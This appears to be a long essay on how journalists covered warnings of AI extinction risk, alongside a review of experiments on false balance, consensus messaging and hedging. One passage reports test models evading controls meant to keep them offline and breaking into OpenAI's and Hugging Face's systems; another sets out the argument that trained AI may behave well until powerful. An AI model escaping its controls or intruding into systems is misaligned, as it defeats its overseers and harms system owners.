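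Cooper's question was a good one, but Coxon's answer couldn't settle it, because a researcher can vouch for colleagues' sincerity without knowing what the company's lobbyists tell Congress. A useful follow-up would have been which bills OpenAI and Anthropic had supported or opposed, because reporters can check the answer.

CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) included Coxon's most vivid language in its summary, where he said that AI's development "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*. This was an odd comparison for him to make, because sceptics usually use it to ridicule the idea that AI is dangerous. It helps an audience picture the danger without giving them a reason to expect it.

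Coxon came closest to offering evidence when he told Bret Baier on Fox News that there was "hard proof that we don't know how to control" very intelligent AI systems, according to Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026). An interviewer should ask what the proof is. The best candidate is an incident described in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website. In August OpenAI acknowledged that models in an internal security test had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broken into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

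That proves OpenAI's controls failed, although the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. It doesn't show that a future system would want to harm people or that nobody could stop it. A loss of control would end in extinction only if both were true, so an interviewer needs to ask about each separately.

Fox also changed Coxon's deadline. Markey (2026) wrote in the introduction to Baier's podcast, *One on One*, that Coxon was warning of a threat "within the next decade". Coxon's post had said by the end of the decade, little more than three years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. If Hubinger's ten-year risk were 10% and the same every year, the chance of extinction by the end of 2029 would be about 3.4%. Hubinger may think the risk is higher early or late in the ten years, but his figure alone doesn't support Coxon's date.

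*Researcher who departed AI role over fears of racing into extinction* (Shea, 2026), which covered the Fox interview, led with the claim that people were "begging" for regulation. Viewers can't judge whether the industry is begging for regulation without knowing which kind, because the word could mean anything from safety tests to a complete halt. Coxon had written that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would cost the companies far more than testing.

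### Whistleblower, doomlord or researcher

Kelly's website and Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower". Gizmodo called him an "AI Doomlord". A Fox News columnist called him "a guy no one's ever heard of", while the Fox podcast introduced him as one of the researchers who had helped build the technology. These four descriptions would lead an audience to listen to him very differently.

"Whistleblower" is the most misleading description, because it suggests that Coxon exposed hidden wrongdoing. He acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believed, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make it do so later. But he had also said in his post that neither company was acting responsibly. He may think that racing is irresponsible even if no company has compromised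 safety yet, and an interviewer could have asked him whether he does.

Journalists were also too quick to say that Coxon had nothing to gain. Ramkumar told PBS viewers that Coxon "no longer has skin in the game". But Coxon's OpenAI shares could rise if people came to think of AI as immensely powerful, and fall if governments banned better models. He also told Wired that he might become an independent commentator, which publicity would help him do, or work for an organisation that audits AI companies, where regulation creates jobs.

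None of this is a good reason to think he is insincere. He gave up shares in a company that was about to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and his OpenAI shares could bias him in either direction. A journalist could introduce him fairly in one sentence: "Jacob Coxon trained AI models at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic; he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving but still owns shares in OpenAI."

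The suspicion of marketing is more plausible for people who stayed than for Coxon. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market debut. Warning investors that the company's future products might kill them would be an unusual way to attract investment, but interviewers should ask Hubinger or Amodei about that, since Coxon can't answer for them. Coxon can speak only about his own post, in which he denied that it was a stunt.

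In Coxon's first long interview after the post, Kelly raised allegations that his warning was political and questions about a connection to Senator Bernie Sanders's AI legislation. This was reasonable, since campaigners should expect questions about their allies. But even if Coxon had helped write the bill, that would only suggest he had planned his campaign, as people also do when the danger is real.

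### Who "the people building AI" are

"The people building AI" could mean a few dozen alignment researchers or everyone at every AI company. According to Kelly's website, Coxon argued that many OpenAI employees had not fully grasped the possible consequences. He therefore can't have meant everyone. A news report carried by Fortune (2026) paraphrased him as warning that "some" of the people working on AI held the belief. That is safer than Coxon's own wording, but it still doesn't indicate how many people he meant.

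His view was probably not a minority view among Anthropic's safety researchers. Several of them endorsed it under their own names, and no colleague of similar rank seems to have contradicted them publicly. But people who disagree with a viral post about their employer have good reasons to keep quiet, and nobody has published a survey of the staff.

Marks's remark about seniority would be important if it were true across the industry, because senior people may know more. But people worried about AI safety founded Anthropic, so its longest-serving employees may already have been worried when they joined.

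Well-known figures outside Anthropic's research staff have given similar numbers. Axios listed Elon Musk at up to 20% and Amodei at 25%, although Amodei was estimating the chance that things go "really, really badly", which doesn't necessarily mean extinction. It listed Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, at 10 to 20% for human extinction. Lichtenberg described Hinton's estimate as the odds of an AI-driven "catastrophe".

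Whether a forecast is a minority view among AI researchers depends on what it claims. Roughly half of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Hubinger's forecast covers only extinction within ten years, so fewer researchers would probably have agreed with it then, though views may have changed a lot since. An interviewer can deal with much of this by asking, "How many of your colleagues would give that number, and how many researchers elsewhere?"

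### What critics said about the coverage

The journalist Karl Bode was the harshest critic. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) argued that Coxon and others had given "zero evidence" and that Coxon had worked at Anthropic only very briefly. He also argued that doomsday talk helps technology companies exaggerate their products and distracts the public from harms such as pollution and damage to workers.

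Bode is right that reporters should have asked for more evidence. No interviewer seems to have got an explanation of why the probability was 10% and not 1%. But he describes Coxon's main concern as a false claim that software has already become sentient, escaped and begun contemplating murder. Coxon told CNN that current AI was not a threat to civilisation, and his argument doesn't depend on software being sentient. A system could pursue a harmful goal without feeling anything, as a computer virus does. Bode's figure of four months also leaves out Coxon's years at OpenAI.

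Bode complains that no journalist asked Coxon how he had voted. He adds that Coxon later went on Fox News, praised President Trump as a dealmaker and agreed with him that doomsday scenarios about global warming were overplayed. That answer deserved a follow-up because Coxon was asking people to trust one doomsday forecast while dismissing others. It may also be evidence of his judgement outside his field. Knowing how he voted would be less useful. Kelly had asked about ties to Sanders, on the left, and Bode suspected sympathy for Trump, but neither would affect whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

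In the *Fortune* article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon's post was vague. The post cited no emails, no dangerous project to shut down and no occasion when executives ignored a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Vagueness is a strong objection to his claim that the companies behave irresponsibly, because conduct leaves records. It is a weaker objection to his forecast, because no internal email could show what a system that doesn't exist yet will do.

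Forlini also complained that Coxon had proposed no new legislation. Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban, but an interviewer could still have asked who would enforce it, how long it would last and what would have to happen before it ended.

The computer scientist Cal Newport found the reaction from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than Coxon's resignation, and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. "Threatened" is the wrong word for a warning, but the obvious question for Hubinger is why he keeps working at a company whose technology he thinks has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. He might answer that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and that the race would go on without him. An interviewer could then ask what Anthropic would have to do to make him leave.

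Interviewers should treat sceptics the same way. Newport had appeared in June on Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), whose full headline was about "why" AI leaders were stoking fear. That wording presupposes that they were, just as "Why are the companies ignoring the danger?" presupposes that the companies are ignoring it. A guest who thinks executives are exaggerating should have to give a probability too. Price's argument about catastrophic risks still applies if the answer is 1%, and a guest who answers one in a million should explain how anyone could be so sure.

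Media coverage of the debate left people "uncomfortably short on answers", according to the summary of *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan's (2026) column in *The Irish Times*. The Fox News columnist's excuse was that journalists who cover everything from politics to war can't know how serious the threat is when the technology experts disagree. That is true, but an interviewer can still find out where two experts disagree by asking each of them which step of the other's argument is wrong.

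### The case for airing the warning

In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Axios argued for covering the warnings when the story broke, though it called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". It said that ignoring them would be reckless because people inside the companies see models that the public has not seen, and that members of Congress in particular needed to know what AI's creators believed.

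Seeing unreleased models helps a researcher judge what AI will be able to do in six months, and perhaps how quickly it is improving. It helps much less in judging whether a superintelligence would kill people, because nobody inside the companies has seen one.

A better argument for coverage holds whether or not the insiders are right. If they believe their work could kill everyone, they are taking that risk with other people's lives, and those people have an interest in knowing. If they don't believe it, employees of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars are frightening the public for no good reason, and that is also worth reporting.

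The argument justifies reporting what the researchers believe, but not presenting it as established. Axios handled this fairly well by printing its doubts beside the warning. Terzian's point about invitations applies here, because viewers may reasonably assume that a guest who appears on several networks in two days has persuaded someone in a newsroom. An interviewer can correct that assumption by saying, "We can't verify this forecast, but we think you should know that people at these companies believe it."

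### Yudkowsky and Soares on their book

Yudkowsky and Soares gave dozens of interviews about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the autumn of 2025. Unlike Coxon, they offered an argument rather than an inside story, so interviewers had to test the argument's steps.

The argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and nobody can yet read its goals reliably from those numbers. A model might behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave very differently once it is more powerful. Yudkowsky compares this with evolution, which shaped humans to spread their genes but produced a species that invented contraception. A superintelligence whose goals didn't include human survival could kill people by taking the resources they need to live.

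Ezra Klein interviewed Yudkowsky for over an hour on a *New York Times* podcast in October 2025. He began by asking what it means that companies grow AI instead of crafting it, and later pressed Yudkowsky on why an AI with somewhat wrong goals would kill everyone. That was the right question to press, because many researchers accept that training is imperfect but think small errors would usually have limited effects. They add that engineers, unlike evolution, can inspect a model, test it and train it again.

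Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only while the AI is too weak to resist, and that engineers won't get another try after a serious mistake with a superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether lessons from weaker systems will still hold for much stronger ones. A listener can learn this from an hour-long interview, but probably not from a four-minute slot.

Interviewers could also test a forecaster's confidence. If an argument has five steps that must all be true, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 59% likely. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the forecaster has to be about 99% sure of each step on average. An interviewer could ask Yudkowsky which step he is least sure of, and whether he is 99% sure of that one.

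Yudkowsky has long argued that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, because they forget that several routes may lead to the same result. He thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. His warning about the arithmetic is fair, but he still needs to defend the steps that every route shares, such as the claim that engineers won't learn to control an AI's goals in time.

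A guest's proposed remedy deserves as much interview time as the forecast. If the interviewer asks only whether AI will kill everyone, the audience won't learn what the guest wants them to support. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, with strict controls on the advanced chips used to train AI. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That might be worth it if he is right about the danger, but bombing another country's data centre could start a war.

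Interviewers also need to keep the condition in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Asking "Will AI kill us all?" makes it easy for them to leave that condition out. Interviewers can instead ask what happens if somebody builds superintelligence with today's methods, and how likely it is that somebody will. This separates the two forecasts that combine into an overall risk.

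### Questions in "The AI Doc"

The 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* raised the problem of gentle questioning in a different form. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would live in. He interviewed people who fear AI, including Yudkowsky, then people who are excited about it, and then the heads of leading AI companies, including Altman and Amodei.

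Some reviewers complained that Roher was too easy on the executives. Weiss-Blatt accused the film of false balance and thought it too favorable to the pessimists. Both complaints could be fair, because an interviewer who rarely challenges anyone helps whoever is speaking.

Roher's approach of asking questions as a worried father has some merit, because most of the audience knows as little about AI as he did and would ask the same things. Executives who have prepared for hostile questions may also be more candid with someone who seems to want reassurance. But a father's worries invite guests to talk about how hopeful or frightened they feel. Altman and Amodei run companies that are building the technology, so interviewers should hold them to account by asking what their companies have promised and whether they have kept those promises.

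A documentary-maker also has more time than a news programme. Bennett had seven minutes and one guest. Roher could have taken Yudkowsky's best argument to Altman, filmed the answer and gone back to Yudkowsky with it a month later.

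## Experiments on balance and expert agreement

Suppose people who watch debates about AI extinction worry about it more than people who don't. The debates may have caused the worry, or people who were already worried may be more likely to watch. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning what people read or watch. If one group reads an article that quotes a dissenting expert and another reads the same article without the quotation, any difference in their beliefs that is too large to be chance comes from the quotation. Counting quotations in published articles can't show this effect because it doesn't measure what readers believe.

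However, the reading conditions in these experiments are artificial. Participants usually read one short text online for a small fee and answer questions minutes later, whereas people in southeastern Missouri heard about Browning's earthquake prediction for a year. Experiments are therefore better at showing that a kind of story can mislead people than at showing how much it does so in practice.

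### Vaccines and autism

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only the claims against, only the claims for, or an article about something else. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), they repeated the design with 320 undergraduates and found that balance also made them less willing to vaccinate their future children.

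The vaccine experiments are closer to a minority forecast of disaster than the climate experiments are, because the dissenters in the vaccine articles were raising an alarm, whereas climate dissenters say there is little to worry about.

But the balanced article also contained an argument for a link, which readers of the one-sided article against a link never saw. Some readers may have found that argument persuasive and assumed that some experts must agree with it. They also weren't told how many doctors held each view, and it is fairly sensible to guess that the profession is divided when you know only that one expert says yes and another says no.

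In a review of other early experiments, the psychologist Derek Koehler noted that they gave mixed results. Corbett and Durfee found in 2004 that mentioning studies with opposite results reliably affected how certain the science seemed, but quoting a scientist who disagreed did not. In 2012 Jensen and Hurley gave people pairs of conflicting articles, which made them less certain about one issue and more certain about another.

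### When readers can see the tally

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) ran a stricter test by telling all participants exactly how many experts were on each side. If balance misleads people only because they lack this information, the effect should disappear.

Koehler's first experiment used film reviews. For each of ten unnamed films, participants saw a table of how many reviews were positive, mixed and negative. Critics mostly liked five of the films and were divided on the other five. One group also read excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score out of 100 on a review website. The excerpts should have made almost no difference, since any film with 30 reviews has a best one and a worst one.

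The excerpts made a small difference. People who saw only the table put the two kinds of film 35.4 points apart on average, while those who also read the excerpts put them 34.3 points apart. On Koehler's main measure, which adjusts for how each person used the scale, the difference was barely statistically significant, both in this experiment and when he repeated it. In a third version, he had participants rate each excerpt before estimating the score. The gap then fell from about 35 points to about 30, and the result was much less likely to be due to chance. Koehler suspects that real news stories are more like this third version, because readers pay more attention to a quotation than to a background statistic.

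He also asked participants in the third version whether the reviews often disagreed with one another, and the excerpts had a very large effect on their answers. This is weaker evidence than the size of the effect suggests, because participants had just read ten pairs of reviews chosen for their disagreement and could reasonably have been describing those reviews rather than the critics as a whole.

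The second domain was economics, where experts agreed or disagreed with a statement, as they do in most news stories about a dispute. The 393 participants each saw one of four statements that a panel of leading American economists had voted on. The panel largely agreed on two of them. 93% thought a carbon tax was a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules, and 86% thought surge pricing for taxis benefited consumers. The panel was split on whether automation was holding down wages (40% agreed and 24% disagreed) and whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment (38% agreed and 36% disagreed). Some participants saw only the percentages, and others also read a comment from an economist on each side.

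Koehler measured perceived agreement with three questions: how much the panel agreed, how likely two randomly chosen members were to share an opinion, and how many of another 20 economists would accept the statement. The correct answer to the second question can be calculated from the panel's percentages. For the carbon tax, 93% agreed, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed, so the chance of a match is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%. For the minimum wage, it is about 35%.

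On the three measures combined, the two comments made economists seem to agree less about the carbon tax and surge pricing, but made little difference for the two disputed statements. Readers of the comments were also less inclined to say that the economists agreed enough about the carbon tax and surge pricing to guide government policy. The comments had these effects even though the economist who objected to surge pricing conceded that it was "probably a good policy".

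The question about 20 further economists, the one closest to simple counting, showed no clear effect by itself, which limits the conclusion. Many participants could apparently still use the tally when he asked them for a number, even though the comments had changed their general sense of how far the experts agreed. That general sense is still a concern for editors, because readers rarely work out a percentage after reading an article.

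### Why two voices sound like an even split

Koehler didn't test why this happens, but suggested several explanations. One is that people give too little weight to how an example was chosen. In a 1980 experiment, people who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard thought worse of guards in general, even when they knew the researchers had picked him for his unusual cruelty. A reader may likewise know that a reporter went looking for a dissenter and still treat the dissenter as typical.

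People also tend to spread their estimates evenly over the options in front of them, so a story with two sides pulls them towards 50-50. Conflict may also make people feel unsure, and unsure people avoid extreme answers such as "nearly all experts agree".

Memory probably adds to the problem outside the laboratory. An argument about rogue machines or sick children is easier to remember than a percentage, and people tend to believe what they can easily recall, as the psychologist David Rapp told ScienceBlog. Forgetting can't explain Koehler's economics results, though, because the percentages were on the same screen as the questions.

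Rapp also thinks that readers shown two sides tend to prefer the more comforting one. That fits the findings on climate change but not those on vaccines, where the balanced article left readers less sure that vaccines were harmless. In both cases, readers moved towards the minority view.

### Repairing the damage

*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change. Participants read a contrarian's argument, either alone or next to a climate scientist's. In both cases, the contrarian's argument lowered their estimate of how far experts agree, whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. An editor therefore can't rely on an honest description of a guest's credentials to prevent this effect.

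A weight-of-evidence statement, which describes the broader expert consensus, worked better. When people read one after the contrarian's argument, their beliefs became no less accurate, and some became more accurate. The researchers concluded that such statements may let journalists include fringe voices without making settled questions look controversial, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021).

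This seems to conflict with Koehler, whose participants had perfect information about the experts and were still misled. Both findings can be true, because a consensus statement can more than make up for false balance without removing its effect. Suppose a contrarian lowers a reader's estimate by five points and a consensus statement raises it by eight. The estimate ends up three points higher, but it would have been eight points higher without the contrarian.

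Warning people in advance also helps. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker found that falsely balanced articles lowered perceived agreement about climate change, and that explaining beforehand how such articles mislead prevented this. Telling people about the consensus beforehand protected them best. But Cook and colleagues cite an experiment by van der Linden and colleagues in which misinformation cancelled the benefit of a consensus message, perhaps because the misinformation attacked the consensus itself. This is likely to be a problem for AI too, because a sceptical guest can answer Grace and colleagues' survey with the objections that Dietterich and others have already made.

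Television programmes can also invite more guests from the majority. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch tested this in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (2020), three laboratory experiments in which 887 people watched televised discussions of vaccination. Outnumbering the denier did not measurably reduce the harm to viewers' attitudes, but warning viewers about false balance beforehand did. Most participants were students, who may be better than most viewers at acting on a warning. ScienceUpFirst summarises a larger experiment, on about 13,000 Americans, in which the most successful climate messages combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates. None of the messages persuaded people to donate more to environmental causes.

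### Knowing what experts think and agreeing with them

Readers can learn what experts believe without changing their own minds. The largest study of this is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), in which Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Beforehand, participants' average estimate of that figure was about 85%.

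The table compares these results with those of Koehler's film experiments. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. An effect of 0.47 means the average person who read the 97% message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of those who did not. With no effect, that figure would be 50%.

| What participants read | What the researchers measured | Effect size (d) |
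|---|---|---|
| Two clashing reviews with the tally | Loss of ability to tell agreed from disputed films | 0.29 and 0.35 |
| The same, with each review rated first | The same | 0.59 |
| "97% of climate scientists agree" | Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 |
| The same | Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| The same | Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| The same | Support for public action | 0.02 |

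The message corrected participants' estimates of how much climate scientists agree, but changed their own views very little. It may have a larger effect on other people, because the participants were online volunteers, two-thirds had degrees, and many already accepted climate change. It corrected estimates more among people who distrusted climate scientists, mainly because their estimates had been further off.

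A plain sentence in a news story can have a similar effect. *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information* (Rode, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,048 people. Some read an article about climate change, and others read the same article with a consensus statement added. The statement raised readers' estimates of scientific agreement, whether they read it in the article or on its own.

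Researchers disagree about whether correcting people's view of expert agreement also changes their own beliefs and their support for action. The "gateway belief model" holds that it changes their beliefs and emotions a little, and that these changes then increase support for action. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a 2017 critique, lists experiments in which consensus messages had no effect on policy views or beliefs, and some in which they backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. The 27-country test found no backfire on the right. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pooled earlier studies and concluded that the messages do increase support for action. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025) reanalysed two experiments, with 207 and 755 Americans, and found that misinformation lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, which in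 turn weakened their support for action.

The evidence for the later links in such chains is partly correlational, because researchers can randomly assign who reads a message but not whose estimate of the consensus changes. People who update their estimates may differ in other ways from people who don't. The direct effect of 0.02 on support for action is therefore the safer guide to what one sentence can do.

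Results for a health scare were stronger. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (2015), van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach found that people who read about doctors' agreement on vaccines scored 2.15 on a measure of belief in the autism link, compared with 3.07 among those who did not. The comparison group had only 43 people, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

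### AI has no 97%

Climate and vaccine researchers could judge a remedy by whether it moved people towards the right answer. A participant who thought that 85% of climate scientists agreed was 12 points below the correct figure of 97%. Researchers can't score answers about AI this way, because individual experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from about zero to 99%, a divergence that Field set out to explain. They can only check whether an answer matches the one that a particular group gave in a particular survey.

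The effect also depends on which claim a story is about. Koehler's two comments barely changed readers' sense of agreement when the economists were divided. They obscured agreement most on the carbon tax and surge pricing statements, which only 2 and 4% of economists rejected. If AI is similar, pairing a worried researcher with a sceptic should mislead few people about whether experts think extinction is possible, but more people about whether experts think it is nearly certain. In 2023, at most about one in twenty researchers thought it nearly certain, which is close to the share of economists who rejected those two statements.

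An accurate weight-of-evidence sentence about extinction must be longer than "97% of scientists agree". A reporter could use Grace and colleagues' survey to write: "In October 2023, 1,321 researchers published in leading AI venues estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power; at least half said 5% or less, and about four in ten or more said at least 10%."

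Each detail in that sentence prevents a misreading. The group is named because Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, so a survey of safety specialists would give higher numbers. The date is included because opinion may have changed considerably in three years. The description of the outcome keeps readers from taking the figures as estimates of extinction alone, and the spread shows that experts have not agreed on 5%. A careful reporter with room for another sentence would add the 15% response rate.

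A short summary of a survey can be accurate and still mislead. "About four in ten AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe" and "Half of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or less" describe the same answers. Reporters can simply count the climate scientists who agree that humans cause warming, but to count AI researchers they first have to choose a cut-off probability, and that choice determines whether the sentence sounds alarming. Reporting both figures avoids this problem.

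Koehler cites an experiment by Kortenkamp and Basten in which vague wording, describing a dissenter as "one of the few who disagrees", did not fully undo the effect of balance. He also cites one by Dixon and colleagues in which numbers about vaccine experts worked better with a photograph of scientists from the majority. For AI, a picture of 100 researchers, coloured by the probability of catastrophe each gave, might also help, and would show the spread of views faster than a long sentence.

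### Experiments that mention AI experts

Researchers have begun to test how people respond to news of AI experts' opinions, but not opinions about catastrophe. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments on messages about scientists' agreement that AI can benefit society. The messages raised perceived agreement, which was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these in turn with more support for AI research. The gateway model's weakness applies here too, since the reported effects on support were indirect.

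In March 2024 Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang had 2,440 American adults read that experts predicted AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Different groups read that this would happen by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a comparison group got no date. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), and none of the dates changed support for retraining or a basic income much. The researchers suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable. If so, an expert who names a very early date for a catastrophe could convince fewer people, though the finding may not apply to extinction, which is a much less familiar idea than losing a job.

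People may also trust AI experts less than climate scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which people trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists and scientists in general, mostly because they feared that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. This distrust could make a sentence about what AI researchers think less persuasive. It might not make a warning less persuasive, because people who distrust AI scientists for building something dangerous have no reason to doubt them when they say it is dangerous.

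The closest thing to a test of balance on extinction risk is the Harvard event in March 2026, where the audience heard a talk about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a conversation between two sides and a question session. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The event centred on the book and there was no comparison group, so the effect of the sceptical side of the conversation is unknown. But after hearing two sides, the audience's median estimate was further from the 5% that researchers had given.

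Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows people the spread of AI researchers' extinction estimates and then asks what they think researchers believe. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Four groups could each read a different version of an article about Hubinger's warning: the original, one with a sceptic added, one with the weight-of-evidence sentence, and one with both. Participants would then sort 100 imaginary AI researchers by the probability of extinction each would give, and the experimenters would compare the answers with the survey. Detecting an effect as small as Koehler's usually takes about 175 people in each group, or 700 in all. At Koehler's rate of 25 cents per participant, paying them would cost $175.

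## Experiments on hedging, dire warnings and false alarms

Jensen (2007), in *Simplifying Science*, observed that news coverage routinely leaves out the caveats and limitations of research. If audiences think less of forecasters who express doubt, a forecaster who says 95% has an unfair advantage over a colleague who says "somewhere between 1 and 20%". Researchers have tested many times whether audiences react this way, though mostly with stories about health, climate, sport and official statistics.

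### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

In a 2008 experiment, Jakob Jensen gave 601 people news stories about cancer research, some with the study's limitations and some without. Readers trusted the scientists and the journalists more when a story attributed limitations to the scientists who had done the research. Doubts attributed to outside scientists did not increase trust in this way. SciCommBites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* describes the same pattern and says that research seemed least credible when unaffiliated scientists raised the doubts. *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, a later experiment by Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues with 1,082 people and four cancer stories, found that hedged stories also left readers less fatalistic.

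Hedging a number in words can reduce readers' trust in it more than giving a range does. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested both in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. The unemployment text put the number of jobless people in Britain at 1,484,000. One group read only that figure, a second also read that the true figure was between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, and a third also read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 without a hedge, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the words. The difference between no hedge and a range was small enough to be due to chance.

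Across four pooled experiments, giving a numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while describing the uncertainty in words lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, but the verbal description lowered that trust by 0.21 standard deviations.

The comparison is a little unfair because the verbal hedge was less precise than the numerical range. According to the range, the unemployment figure could be wrong by about 5%, but "somewhat higher or lower" could mean 5% or 30%. Readers who trusted the verbal version less may have noticed that they had learned less from it.

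Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test on the BBC News website, in which 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article. Some versions said that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, some said "an estimated 3.9%", and some added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made readers notice the uncertainty but did not reduce their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. The word "estimated" made no clear difference to any of their answers, so a reporter who writes "an estimated 10% chance of extinction" probably does not convey to readers that the figure is uncertain.

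Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* summarises a study of more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. Giving a range slightly reduced trust in COVID statistics but not in their source, while vague words reduced trust in both. The study itself, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, notes earlier research suggesting that people may distrust very wide ranges. That could be a problem for reporting on AI, where individual experts' estimates of the risk run from about zero to 99%.

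These statistics also describe the present or the recent past. An expert who gives a range may seem careful when the subject is last month's unemployment, but may seem to be guessing when it is the end of the world.

### Best case, worst case and storm surge

Lauren Howe and colleagues tested hedging by showing 1,174 American adults a prediction that global warming would raise sea levels by about four feet over the next century. Some people read only that prediction, some also read a worst case of seven feet, and some read both the worst case and a best case of one foot. De Witte (2019), in *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*, reports that giving both the best and worst cases increased the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. The worst case alone did not increase trust.

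Half the participants then read that storm surge could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". Among them, the benefit of the range disappeared, and the share with high trust was 4.9 percentage points lower than among people who had read only the single estimate. Howe concludes in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that acknowledging too much uncertainty backfires.

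The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that a range helps. The storm-surge sentence introduced a second danger as well as a second uncertainty, and some readers may have taken it as scaremongering. The researchers also divided the participants among six versions of the message, with roughly 200 people for each, so both percentages are imprecise.

Headline writers tend to print only the worst-case number, as they did with 150 million bird flu deaths. Printing the full range is more accurate and, if Howe's result holds for other subjects, also makes scientists more credible.

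An expert on extinction may be unable to give honest upper and lower limits on a forecast. A sea-level scientist can calculate how much ice there is to melt, but any limits on Hubinger's "more than 10%" would be personal judgements, like the figure itself. A reporter can still ask for them, and an answer such as "My best guess is 10%, and I'd be surprised if a well-informed person said less than 1 or more than 50" would give readers more information than the 10% alone.

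### Disagreement is different from a range

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, found a pattern in results that had looked contradictory. They collected 48 publications reporting 68 experiments on 38,947 people, and sorted the experiments by the kind of uncertainty participants had read about. They counted an effect as negative if people believed the message less, found it less credible or became less willing to follow its advice.

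| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Effects in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A range, or "a 65% chance" | Positive or none |
| Deficient | "Much remains unknown" | Mixed |
| Scientific | "Things may change in the future" | Mixed, from few studies |
| Consensus | Experts or studies disagree | Negative or none |

The review counted results in each direction, and many of the experiments were small, so it can't show how large the effects are. Gustafson and Rice's own earlier experiment, *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (2019), tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans. Only disagreement among experts did any harm, and only for climate change, not for food labelling or dangerous machinery.

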